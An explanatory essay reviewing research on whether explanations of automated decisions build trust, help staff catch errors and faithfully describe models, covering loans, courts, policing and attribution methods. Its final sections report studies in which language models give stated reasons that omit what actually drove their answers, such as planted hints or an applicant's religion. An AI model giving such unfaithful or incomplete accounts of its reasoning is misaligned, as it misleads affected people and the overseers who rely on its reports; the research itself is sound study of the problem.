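When humans made the decision, citing the "applicable regulations" raised trust nearly half as much as a causal explanation did, although it tells applicants nothing about why their case was decided that way. Public authorities always have to follow the applicable regulations, and an official who has misread a file will also believe that the decision complies with them. A bank would be giving the same kind of reason if it wrote that it had assessed an application under its lending criteria.

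The empty reason did even better in the university case. When a human had decided, people rated it as no less fair than either specific explanation and fairer than the general rule. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the rule may have been too long, since an earlier experiment by Kizilcec found that too much information can reduce trust. They conclude that even very brief reasons, which are easy to automate, can make an agency's decisions seem fairer. An empty reason still gives the applicant nothing to check or contest.

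The experiment also gives some support to the case for explanation. For automated decisions, the empty reason achieved only a quarter of the gain of a causal explanation, so people paid attention to the content. In the daycare case, automated decisions trailed human ones by 0.81 points when the letters gave an empty reason, compared with 0.63 when they gave none. An operator that replaces its officials with software and sends everyone the same empty reason will probably persuade fewer people than it hopes.

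Although participants paid attention to the content of the reasons, they had no way to check whether, for example, the nearby centres really were full. An invented reason that was just as long and specific would presumably have earned the same rating. Henning and Langenbach also chose cases in which clear criteria led directly to the outcome, and they say that results could differ for decisions that are more complex or depend on correlations. A score that drops because an applicant resembles other people who defaulted is much harder to present as fair than a rejection because the daycare centres are full.

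### Losing a case in court

A newer experiment measured trust directly and asked about appeals. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none. The results appeared in November 2026 in a ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

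| Rating from 1 to 7 | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in it) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The considerable rise of 1.4 points in cognitive trust took people from clear distrust to just above the scale's midpoint of 4. Affective trust stayed below the midpoint, and people who had received an explanation were still more inclined to appeal than not.

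The researchers attribute the effect to procedural justice, meaning people's sense that the process was fair. Respect was the strongest part of this and accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. This fits the relational theories of fair procedure, which hold that people care about explanations partly as a sign of their standing. It also fits research on courts without AI. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), in *Experimental insight into the fair process effect and its boundary conditions*, note that many studies have linked perceived procedural justice to greater trust in legal authorities and weaker intentions to protest against their decisions.

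Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on which appeals disappear. People who understand why they lost may stop pursuing hopeless cases, which saves them and the courts time and money. But people with good cases may also give up because the court treated them politely. The results in the press release don't distinguish correct rulings from mistaken ones, so they are compatible with both possibilities.

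An invented example shows why the average cannot settle this. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60% of them appeal, whether the ruling was right or wrong. The court then starts explaining its rulings, and total appeals fall by a quarter.

| | Wrong rulings appealed (of 100) | Correct rulings appealed (of 900) | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
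| No explanation | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 45 | 405 | 450 |
| Explanation that helps people see errors | 80 | 370 | 450 |

The reassuring explanation leaves 15 more wrong rulings unchallenged than before, while the helpful one leads people to appeal 20 more of them. A court that counted only appeals would get the same number in both cases. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would have to put a detectable mistake into some of the rulings and test whether the explanations made the participants who received those rulings more likely to appeal.

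In the Dublin results, explaining how the AI works in general and explaining the particular recommendation lowered the intention to appeal by similar amounts, 0.80 and 0.93 points. A general explanation gives litigants little help in judging whether their own ruling is correct, so the effects should have clearly differed if understanding the decision were what discouraged appeals. This is weak evidence for the less flattering reading, because participants were imagining a case and may not have had any facts about it with which to spot an error.

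A respectful letter about how the bank's scoring works might raise the loan applicant's trust as much as one that mentions two late payments, but the general letter would not help her find the false entries on her file.

People can also accept a decision without learning anything about how a system works. In an experiment with 181 participants, Fulay, Bakker and Kubin (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used AI to present the experiences and beliefs behind other people's views on a collective decision. Exploring these experiences and beliefs raised perceived legitimacy and trust, even though every participant encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Letting people adjust an outcome also raised acceptance in the experiments described earlier.

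The participants in the German and Dublin experiments read about decisions that did not affect them. A real litigant who may lose a home or a benefit could react differently to the same text. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of UK evidence, found no study of the effects on people whose own case had gone through an AI-assisted process in the justice system. Evaluations had instead looked at the experience of the staff who operate the systems.

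### What people say they want

Surveys reach people outside the laboratory, but they record opinions, not what people do after a refusal. The most relevant is *How do people feel about AI?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The institutes surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024 and deliberately oversampled people with low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people.

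When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% of respondents chose laws and regulation, 65% chose procedures for appealing against its decisions, and 61% chose information about how AI systems had made decisions about them. The figure for laws had been 62% two years earlier. The order of these answers gives some support to the view that control matters more than explanation, but the gap between appeals and information is only four percentage points. Respondents could choose both, and most apparently see no need to pick one over the other. Having the information also makes an appeal easier to write.

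Few of them can have been speaking from experience, since only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits and 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, compared with 93% for driverless cars. Concern about the welfare systems had nevertheless risen from 44% to 59% in two years. Explaining individual decisions can do little for people's trust in a system they have not heard of until they receive a decision from it.

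However, Nussberger and colleagues found in 2022 that people value explanations but put accuracy first when the two conflict. People who would judge systems by their proven performance can fairly cite this result. But it doesn't show how often the two conflict, and the comparisons of readable and opaque models found that they often do not on tabular data such as credit records. People also have good reason to want the most accurate system for everyone, and may still want to know what happened if it gets their own case wrong.

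People may also want information about cases other than their own. In *In AI We Trust?* (2019), participants evaluated decision-making processes that varied in several ways, including whether information was available about decisions made for others. That information had significant but small effects on every aspect of trust measured. One participant complained that without it a judge could not see whether a recommendation was consistent with earlier ones. This is a good complaint, because comparing cases would expose Le Merrer and Trédan's bouncer.

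### When people distrust whoever is explaining

All of this assumes that people take an explanation at face value. Someone who already distrusts a police force or a bank has little reason to, because the explanation comes from the same organisation as the decision.

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of a predictive policing system, which uses past crime data and other information to suggest where police should look for offenders. Twelve retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public played the part of police. They saw the suggested locations either without an explanation or with one in text, pictures, or both. The explanations listed the main factors and their weights, the system's confidence, and a similar case from police records.

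No form of explanation helped to make participants' trust well placed. Combining text and pictures raised the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. Even the evidence for the rise in trust is weak, because only 12 officers were spread over four versions. Many participants fell into confirmation bias, favouring information that supported what they already thought. The paper's title, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, quotes the most sceptical reaction.

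This reaction is reasonable. Suppose police have patrolled one neighbourhood heavily for years and so have recorded more crime there. The system sends them back, and they record still more. A faithful explanation would cite "historical crime data" as the main reason for choosing the neighbourhood, which would confirm the critic's objection. Rudin and colleagues, quoted by Atf and Lewis, similarly say that readable models can create distrust as well as trust, because they let people judge which is appropriate.

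The Delft experiment had no participants in the role of people the police watch, and Mehrotra and colleagues expressly left affected people out of its scope. The Ada Lovelace survey suggests that affected people may start with less trust. In the survey, 39% of the general public worried about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents. Both groups were also more likely to worry about false accusations.

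Distrust of an institution can also make people more favourable to software. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study in which people generally preferred human judges to AI judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority group did. People may be comparing software with whoever would otherwise decide. If so, a defendant who expects prejudice from a judge may prefer software, but software used by the police would not reassure someone who expects prejudice from the police.

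Operators can exploit this comparison without explaining anything. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that people find the use of AI less problematic when they are reminded of human decision-makers' failings. The researchers warn that anyone who wants the public to accept a system might therefore emphasize human error instead of showing that the system is fair. For example, a welfare agency could truthfully say that its caseworkers used to make many mistakes, even if its new fraud model makes more.

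A project in Vienna is a more benign example of trust that depends on the source of the information. Atf and Lewis describe how residents of the Aspern district helped researchers build an online tool that showed people their carbon footprint from travel. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the data and calculations, but it made little difference to whether they meant to use the tool. They trusted the tool mainly because researchers had made it, rather than a company that wanted to profit from it. They had little at stake, unlike someone refused a loan, but their reasoning applies to loans too. An applicant who thinks the bank is looking for excuses will not believe a better-written letter, though she might believe a consumer organisation that had checked her file and the formula.

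## Do explanations help staff tell right outputs from wrong ones?

Loan officers, unlike refused applicants, can overrule a score, so they need explanations that help them tell right scores from wrong ones. An explanation that makes officers agree more often with right and wrong scores alike does not help them tell the two apart, although it can seem to.

Suppose the score is right about 80 of 100 applicants. Without explanations, the officer follows 68 of the 80 right scores and overrides 10 of the 20 wrong ones, making 78 right decisions. With persuasive explanations, the officer follows 76 of the right scores but overrides only 4 of the wrong ones, making 80 right decisions. The total improves even though the officer catches fewer mistakes, and the bank would have got the same 80 by following every score without an officer.

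Raees and Papangelis (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people follow the right advice. They warn that counting agreements can mislead, because an officer who had already decided to refuse will agree with advice to refuse, whatever the explanation. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people therefore decided once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then count how often people corrected a mistake after good advice, and how often they kept a right answer when the advice was wrong.

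### What explanations add to advice

Haag's meta-analysis pooled 33 studies from 27 articles on how accurately people choose between fixed options. It gives results as standardised differences, which are the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much accuracy varies from person to person. If officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.52 would mean 5.2 more right decisions in every hundred, and 0.09 would mean 0.9 more.

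| Comparison | Standardised difference |
|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no support | 0.52 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| – studies with some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 |
| – feature attributions only | 0.11 |
| – explanations by similar examples only | 0.07 (not significant) |
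| – counterfactual explanations only | −0.02 (not significant) |

People clearly do better with AI advice and explanations than with no help, but most of the gain seems to come from the advice. Explanations add an average of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), which is probably an overestimate. Haag rated each study with a standard checklist that covers, for example, whether the researchers assigned people to groups properly and whether they dropped participants afterwards. Explanations seemed to help more in weaker studies. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

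The average is small, and explanations seem to work well in few settings. Five unusual results account for most of the disagreement between the studies, and without them the average is 0.10.

The type of explanation made no significant difference, but this is only weak evidence that all types are equally good, since the true figure for counterfactuals could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.26 and 0.21. Haag suspects that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type.

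An average gain close to zero could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations help when the advice is right and do harm when it is wrong, as in the bank example. Haag's figures measure overall accuracy, so they do not show which of these is happening, but some individual experiments can.

### How explanations persuade people of wrong answers

The best-known experiments are several years old and used much weaker AI than today's. They are still useful evidence of how people respond to explanations, which has probably changed less.

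Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed the bank's problem in earlier studies. Explanations brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI alone was more accurate. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time by themselves and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for reviews and a short written argument for test questions.

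On beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that most influenced that answer reached 88%. Working with the AI improved accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. On both beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Replacing LIME's explanations with ones written by a person did not significantly improve the results on reviews.

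Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's wrong answers improved people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing its confidence alone. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious errors. If so, explanations are least dangerous when an officer could have spotted the mistake without them.

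*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a hiring experiment run in 2022. The 218 participants rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Everyone saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from the software. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw bar charts showing how five facts about each applicant had raised or lowered the score.

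People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not, even though the charts should have helped them spot the errors. In one chart, final grade and English counted heavily or moderately against an applicant whose CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. The charts made no significant difference to how closely people followed the accurate scores, but they made people feel that they understood the software better.

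Hunsicker and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, which would be weak evidence on its own. About 40% of the participants had experience as recruiters, and controlling for this did not change the result. Participants' ratings differed from the wrong scores by 27 points on average and from the accurate ones by only 15, so they could partly tell the two apart, but the charts made them worse at it.

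In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues suggest why the same explanation can both help and harm. In 2025 they asked 200 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to judge whether cars were worth more than 15,000 dollars. Half of them saw SHAP explanations of the AI's advice, which made the AI seem more transparent. Seeing the AI as more transparent was directly linked to fewer switches from right answers to wrong ones. But people who saw it as more transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both of these were linked to more such switches.

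The point about responsibility matters for loan officers because they have to answer for their decisions. An officer who sees the reasons for a score set out neatly on screen may feel less responsible for the decision. However, this part of the evidence is correlational. Matschak and colleagues chose at random who saw explanations, but they measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire, so something else about the participants could explain the links between these three.

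### Readable models and the third bathroom

Rudin could reply that these results count against after-the-fact explanations, and that staff would do better with a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested such models with 3,800 people.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats in New York, most of them with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum, like the bank's score. For example, it added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom. The formula had either two inputs or eight, and some participants saw it while others saw only its result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared all the versions on flats for which the rounded predictions were identical, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

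People who could read the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who used the opaque eight-input version, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last flat, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen to make the formula go wrong. The formula added 700,000 dollars for the two extra bathrooms, regardless of whether a one-bedroom flat needs them. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, produced the same result.

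Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked how unusual the flat was. Two further experiments support this. When people estimated the prices before they saw the model, those with a readable formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note on the screen pointed out that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of the readable formula almost disappeared.

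This is good evidence that readability does not by itself help people catch a mistake in a single case. It does not weaken Rudin's other arguments, because a developer who reads "350,000 dollars per bathroom" can still correct the formula before anybody uses it. The participants were also laypeople, paid the same fee whether or not they caught the error. A loan officer who works with the same three-input formula every day might find it less distracting.

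### The cost of checking

If people overlook errors because the model interferes with their own thinking, it may help to make them think first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this idea, called cognitive forcing. One version asks people for their own answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that helped people rely on the right advice. They list feature-based explanations, explanations by example and displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect.

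Thinking before accepting an AI's answer takes time, and people don't always think it's worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) treat reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. Someone will check an AI's judgement of an email to their boss more carefully than its judgement of a stranger's tweet. On this view, overreliance can be a sensible response to a workload.

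Suppose a loan officer has forty files to clear by evening, and the score is wrong about two of them. If checking a file takes 20 minutes, checking all forty takes more than 13 hours, so the officer will probably follow the score and accept two mistakes. If an explanation cut each check to 2 minutes, all forty would take 80 minutes, and the officer could reasonably check them all.

Fok and Weld (2023), who had both worked on the experiments with beer and book reviews, generalized this idea into the hypothesis that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. A line drawn through a maze helps because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. Highlighting words in a review does not help in this way, because the reviewer may change their mind in the last sentence, and only someone who reads the whole review will notice.

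The hypothesis fits most of the results so far. The hiring charts are harder to explain, since participants could quite easily have compared them with the CV on the same page. An easy check may therefore be necessary but not sufficient, because people must also think of making it.

An attribution of −12 for late payments would not show either the loan officer or the applicant that the payments are somebody else's. An explanation that displayed the two late-payment entries, with the name and account number on each, would let the officer check them against the applicant's documents in a minute or two. The officer still could not check the prediction itself, because nobody can look up whether the applicant will repay. For forecasts about people, the hypothesis implies that explanations can help staff check the facts behind a score, but not whether the prediction is correct.

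Explanations may help more with fraud flags, because these concern something that has either happened or not. An investigator who learns that a claimant's reported income differs from the employer's records can ask for the payslips.

### Evidence that people can check

Two studies from 2026 bear on the hypothesis, though neither tested it directly. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 crowd workers to assess an AI system that checked whether claims were true. For each of eight claims, participants saw the system's verdict and how certain it was, and could open the two documents used to produce both. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third read neither. Participants in all three groups then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

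Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. The explanations did not significantly change this, and participants said they had relied on the documents more often than on anything else. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to other websites to see the evidence, only 10% to 28% clicked. This is consistent with people checking more when it takes less effort, although the studies differed in other ways too.

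Some people used the explanations in place of the documents. Of the people without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. People who trusted the system more used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the documents less often (−0.29).

These correlations are small, and each accounts for less than a tenth of the differences between people. They also don't show what causes what. Distrust may make people check, as it did for the participant who wrote "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", but checking may also reveal faults that create distrust. Either way, an operator whose staff come to trust a system more has no reason to conclude that they are checking it more. Every group in the experiment could open the documents, so Warren and colleagues could not measure how much worse people would have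 done without them.

In the other study, *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players who cared about the game formed teams with AI systems. On one type of question, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and decided on a final answer.

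The players' own answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%. Someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers would have been right only 78% of the time. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they could have done so. With practice, they also got better at choosing between the two AI answers when these differed.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Players can easily check such an explanation because they can see whether the clue fits the question in front of them. One team switched to the correct answer from a less confident AI because that AI's explanation drew on the text of the question.

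This is only moderate support for Fok and Weld. Gor and colleagues did not vary the explanations at random, and they warn that their study cannot establish causes. For example, it may be easier for an AI to cite a clue when the question is easy, and its answer is then more likely to be right anyway. Explanations also had little influence overall. When teams revised an answer with AI help, they cited explanations as the reason in 4% of decisions and followed the AI teammates' agreement in 55%.

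Players could also mistake the appearance of evidence for evidence. Quotation marks in an explanation were a good predictor of whether players would choose it, but signs that the AI had understood the question better predicted whether it was right. Of the 57 features Gor and colleagues examined, only grounding in evidence was among the six best predictors of both players' choices and correctness. Some of the fact-checkers similarly found documents more credible when they contained statistics, even without knowing who had written them.

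### From crowd workers to loan officers

Most of this research tests people who do not make such decisions for a living. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, and in 7 the AI was simulated. The tasks are short and little depends on them. For example, participants took about 17 seconds to judge a beer review and earned 5 cents for a right answer, plus a bonus if they did very well overall.

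It is hard to say in which direction this distorts the results. A loan officer knows more about credit than a crowd worker and has more to lose from a bad decision, so the officer may spot more errors. But the officer also has a queue of files and perhaps a manager who asks about every override, so following the score is more attractive. The quiz players show that experienced people can use AI advice very well, but those players chose their AI teammates, could silence them on some questions, and competed for fun.

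The outputs in the experiments were also wrong far more often than those of many systems in daily use. Half the scores in the hiring experiment were wrong, as were half the verdicts in the fact-checking one. Someone who sees one wrong score in fifty has much less reason to stay alert.

Loan officers also get less feedback than the people who judged reviews, who learned after each answer whether it was right and so could work out when the AI tended to fail. An officer who refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Even after ten years and thousands of explanations of refusals, the officer may not know which of them accompanied a mistake.

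## Do explanations report what the system did?

An explanation can help a loan officer find a mistake only if it describes what the system did. But a system can have several correct descriptions that seem to contradict each other. Suppose a welfare agency's monitoring system flags anyone whose reported income doesn't match an employer's records (alert A) or who shares an address with another claimant (alert B). One claimant has both alerts and wants to know how much each contributed to her flag.

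Shapley values compare her with a person who has neither alert. Whichever alert is added first triggers the flag, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders attributes half of the flag to each alert. Another common method removes one alert at a time and records what changes. Nothing changes, because the remaining alert still triggers the flag, so this method attributes none of the flag to either alert. Under a counterfactual explanation, she would avoid the flag only if both alerts were absent.

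All three answers are correct, but they answer different questions, so "Why was I flagged?" has no single numerical answer, even though the rule fits on one line.

Now suppose the agency flags only people who have both alerts.

| | Flag for A or B | Flag only for A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Half each | Half each |
| Removing one alert | Changes nothing | Clears the flag |
| Counterfactual explanation | Remove both | Remove either |

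The Shapley values are the same under both rules. To clear the flag under the first rule, the claimant has to disprove both alerts, but under the second it is enough to prove that the address record is wrong. If a letter gives her only the Shapley values, she cannot tell from it whether she has to disprove both alerts.

### Scrambling the model

Researchers have to test explanations of opaque models indirectly because nobody knows the right answers in advance, whereas anyone can work them out for a rule with two alerts. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's output. They reasoned that if an explanation describes a model, changing the model should change the explanation.

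One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layers and working back towards the image. A second test used networks trained on images with randomly assigned labels, from which a network can learn nothing useful about what the images show. The first test would also work on the bank in the loan example. If the bank replaced its three weights with random numbers and its letters still gave late payments as the reason, the letters could not have been describing the formula.

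Some popular methods failed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes one that still showed the outline of a bird after the network's weights were randomized. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. Many of the others produced a sensible-looking picture of a handwritten zero for a network that classified digits no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using any model. The pictures probably convince people because they highlight what a person would have looked at.

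These results are from 2018 and concern image classifiers, so they don't show that SHAP or LIME fails on credit data. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can change when the model changes and still describe it wrongly. But the test showed that looking plausible is very weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### When explanations disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they encountered conflicting explanations of the same output in their daily work. The paper called for principled measures to help them tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

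As the two alerts show, two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sometimes the disagreement is only sampling error. Martens and colleagues give the example of SHAP, which can produce different lists of important inputs when it is run twice with different random seeds. Using more samples will reduce this error.

An explanation that ranks a model's inputs by importance cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this. Suppose a bank's customers with high incomes also tend to have high credit limits. Two models can then be equally accurate although one relies mainly on income and the other mainly on the credit limit. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and the limit first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. Leaving the two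 inputs unranked avoids the conflict but makes the ranking incomplete.

A bank that retrains its model every few months could give two identical applicants different main reasons for refusal, even if each letter accurately described the model in use at the time. American lenders can hardly avoid this because they must select the principal reasons for a refusal. They could reduce it by naming income and credit limit together when the data don't separate their effects.

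### An attribution is not advice

If SHAP or a similar method indicates that a refused applicant's income counted against her, the natural conclusion that a higher income would help can be no better than a guess. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022).

In a simplified case, two banks score applicants on income alone, and both compare the same applicant, who earns 30 thousand, with an average applicant, who earns 36 thousand.

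| Income (thousands) | Score at the first bank | Score at the second bank |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (the applicant) | 35 | 35 |
| 33 | 38 | 32 |
| 36 (the average) | 41 | 41 |

Income is the only input, so at both banks the attribution assigns it the whole gap of −6 between the applicant and the average. But an extra 3 thousand in income would raise her score by 3 points at the first bank and lower it by 3 at the second. The attribution uses only the scores at incomes of 30 and 36 thousand, so it doesn't show how her score would change between them.

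Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this. Imagine somebody who sees only the attribution and has to say which of two ways a model behaves near the applicant, for example whether the score rises or falls with income. Call the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling score the sensitivity, and the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising one the specificity. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

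Tossing a coin achieves 50% on both. Always answering "rising" achieves 100% on one and 0% on the other. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination than these. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method's attributions add up to the gap between the output and the baseline. If the model simply adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP meets both requirements, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method often used on neural networks.
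- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes she is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a class flexible enough to behave in one way near the applicant and bend freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size belong to such a class.

The theorem depends most on the third condition. Anyone who knows that the bank uses a weighted sum can recover the weights from the attributions, so the theorem does not apply to the original loan formula. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME or counterfactual explanations, which don't divide up the gap from an average. The −6 is still a correct measure of how the applicant compares with the average.

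The theorem concerns guarantees, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how well attributions describe real models in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They then checked whether the attributions showed which way an input moved the output and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but nobody could tell beforehand when they would. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

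The tabular networks were small, and the researchers sampled only 20 cases for each dataset, so the results are rough. They still count strongly against the common but invalid inference that a feature with a Shapley value near zero has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' measured survival.

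Changing the input and running the model again is more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs can show whether small changes to a model's ten inputs affect its output, provided the output cannot jump suddenly. The test would raise no false alarms and catch over 90% of real sensitivities. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But an applicant who only wants to know whether credit use of 22.5% would have been enough needs a single run.

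### Reasons from language models

Language models now draft and sometimes make decisions about people, and they can give reasons in fluent prose. But a model generates those reasons the same way it generates any other text, so they may not describe how it reached its answer.

In an early demonstration, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions too, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for that answer and almost never mentioned the pattern.

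In 2025, Anthropic ran a related test on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers put a hint to the answer in the question and looked at cases where the model had evidently used it. Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its working in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

Another Anthropic study from 2025 examined how a model added 36 and 59 internally. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That account was a good justification, because the school method does show that the answer is 95, but it was not a faithful explanation of how the model had computed it.

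All these models are old by now. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that planted cues sway newer models less easily, so tests that rely on such cues are becoming less informative. Mentioning a hint is also weak evidence that a model's reasoning is faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), a newer test of reasoning models, counts the reasoning as faithful only if the hint was a reason for the answer, not if the model mentioned it only to dismiss it.

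Mayne and colleagues tested something more useful to an affected person, which is whether the stated reasons help anyone predict what the model will do next. A language model receives a case, such as a patient's details, and gives a diagnosis with its reasons. A second model sees the case and the diagnosis and predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the reasons and once with them. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons deliver:

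(accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model predicts 70 out of 100 answers correctly without the reasons and 80 with them, the score is 10/30, or 33%. A score of 100% would mean the second model predicted every answer correctly with the reasons.

The 18 models tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were less than a year old when the study appeared but are no longer the best available. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The reasons helped for every model, but even the best model's reasons left about two thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. Reasons helped most with diabetes cases (43%) and least with moral dilemmas (6%).

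Some reasons were badly misleading. All five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading the reasons in about 15% of cases when the weakest model had given them, and in 6% to 9% when a leading model had. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

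Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's reasons with those of a different model that had given the same answer. The original reasons scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which they take as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings. But for the GPT-5 family, the borrowed reasons scored 31.7% and the models' own 35.9%, so the borrowed reasons provided nearly nine tenths of the benefit. These reasons seem to be useful mostly because they are sensible justifications for the answer, which another capable model can supply without having made the decision.

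### What the stated reasons leave out

An explanation can sound sensible but omit a factor that nobody would think to ask about. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such factors in decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions. For the loans, seven language models judged 2,500 invented applications. Another model suggested facts that might influence the decisions and rewrote each application to add or remove them. The researchers then looked for facts that shifted approvals in one direction but were cited as reasons in at most 30% of the decisions that changed.

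Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the ratio of debt to income as a serious concern when explaining the rejection, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when explaining the approval, and it mentioned religion in neither explanation. Across all 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it gave religion as a reason in only 12% of the decisions that changed.

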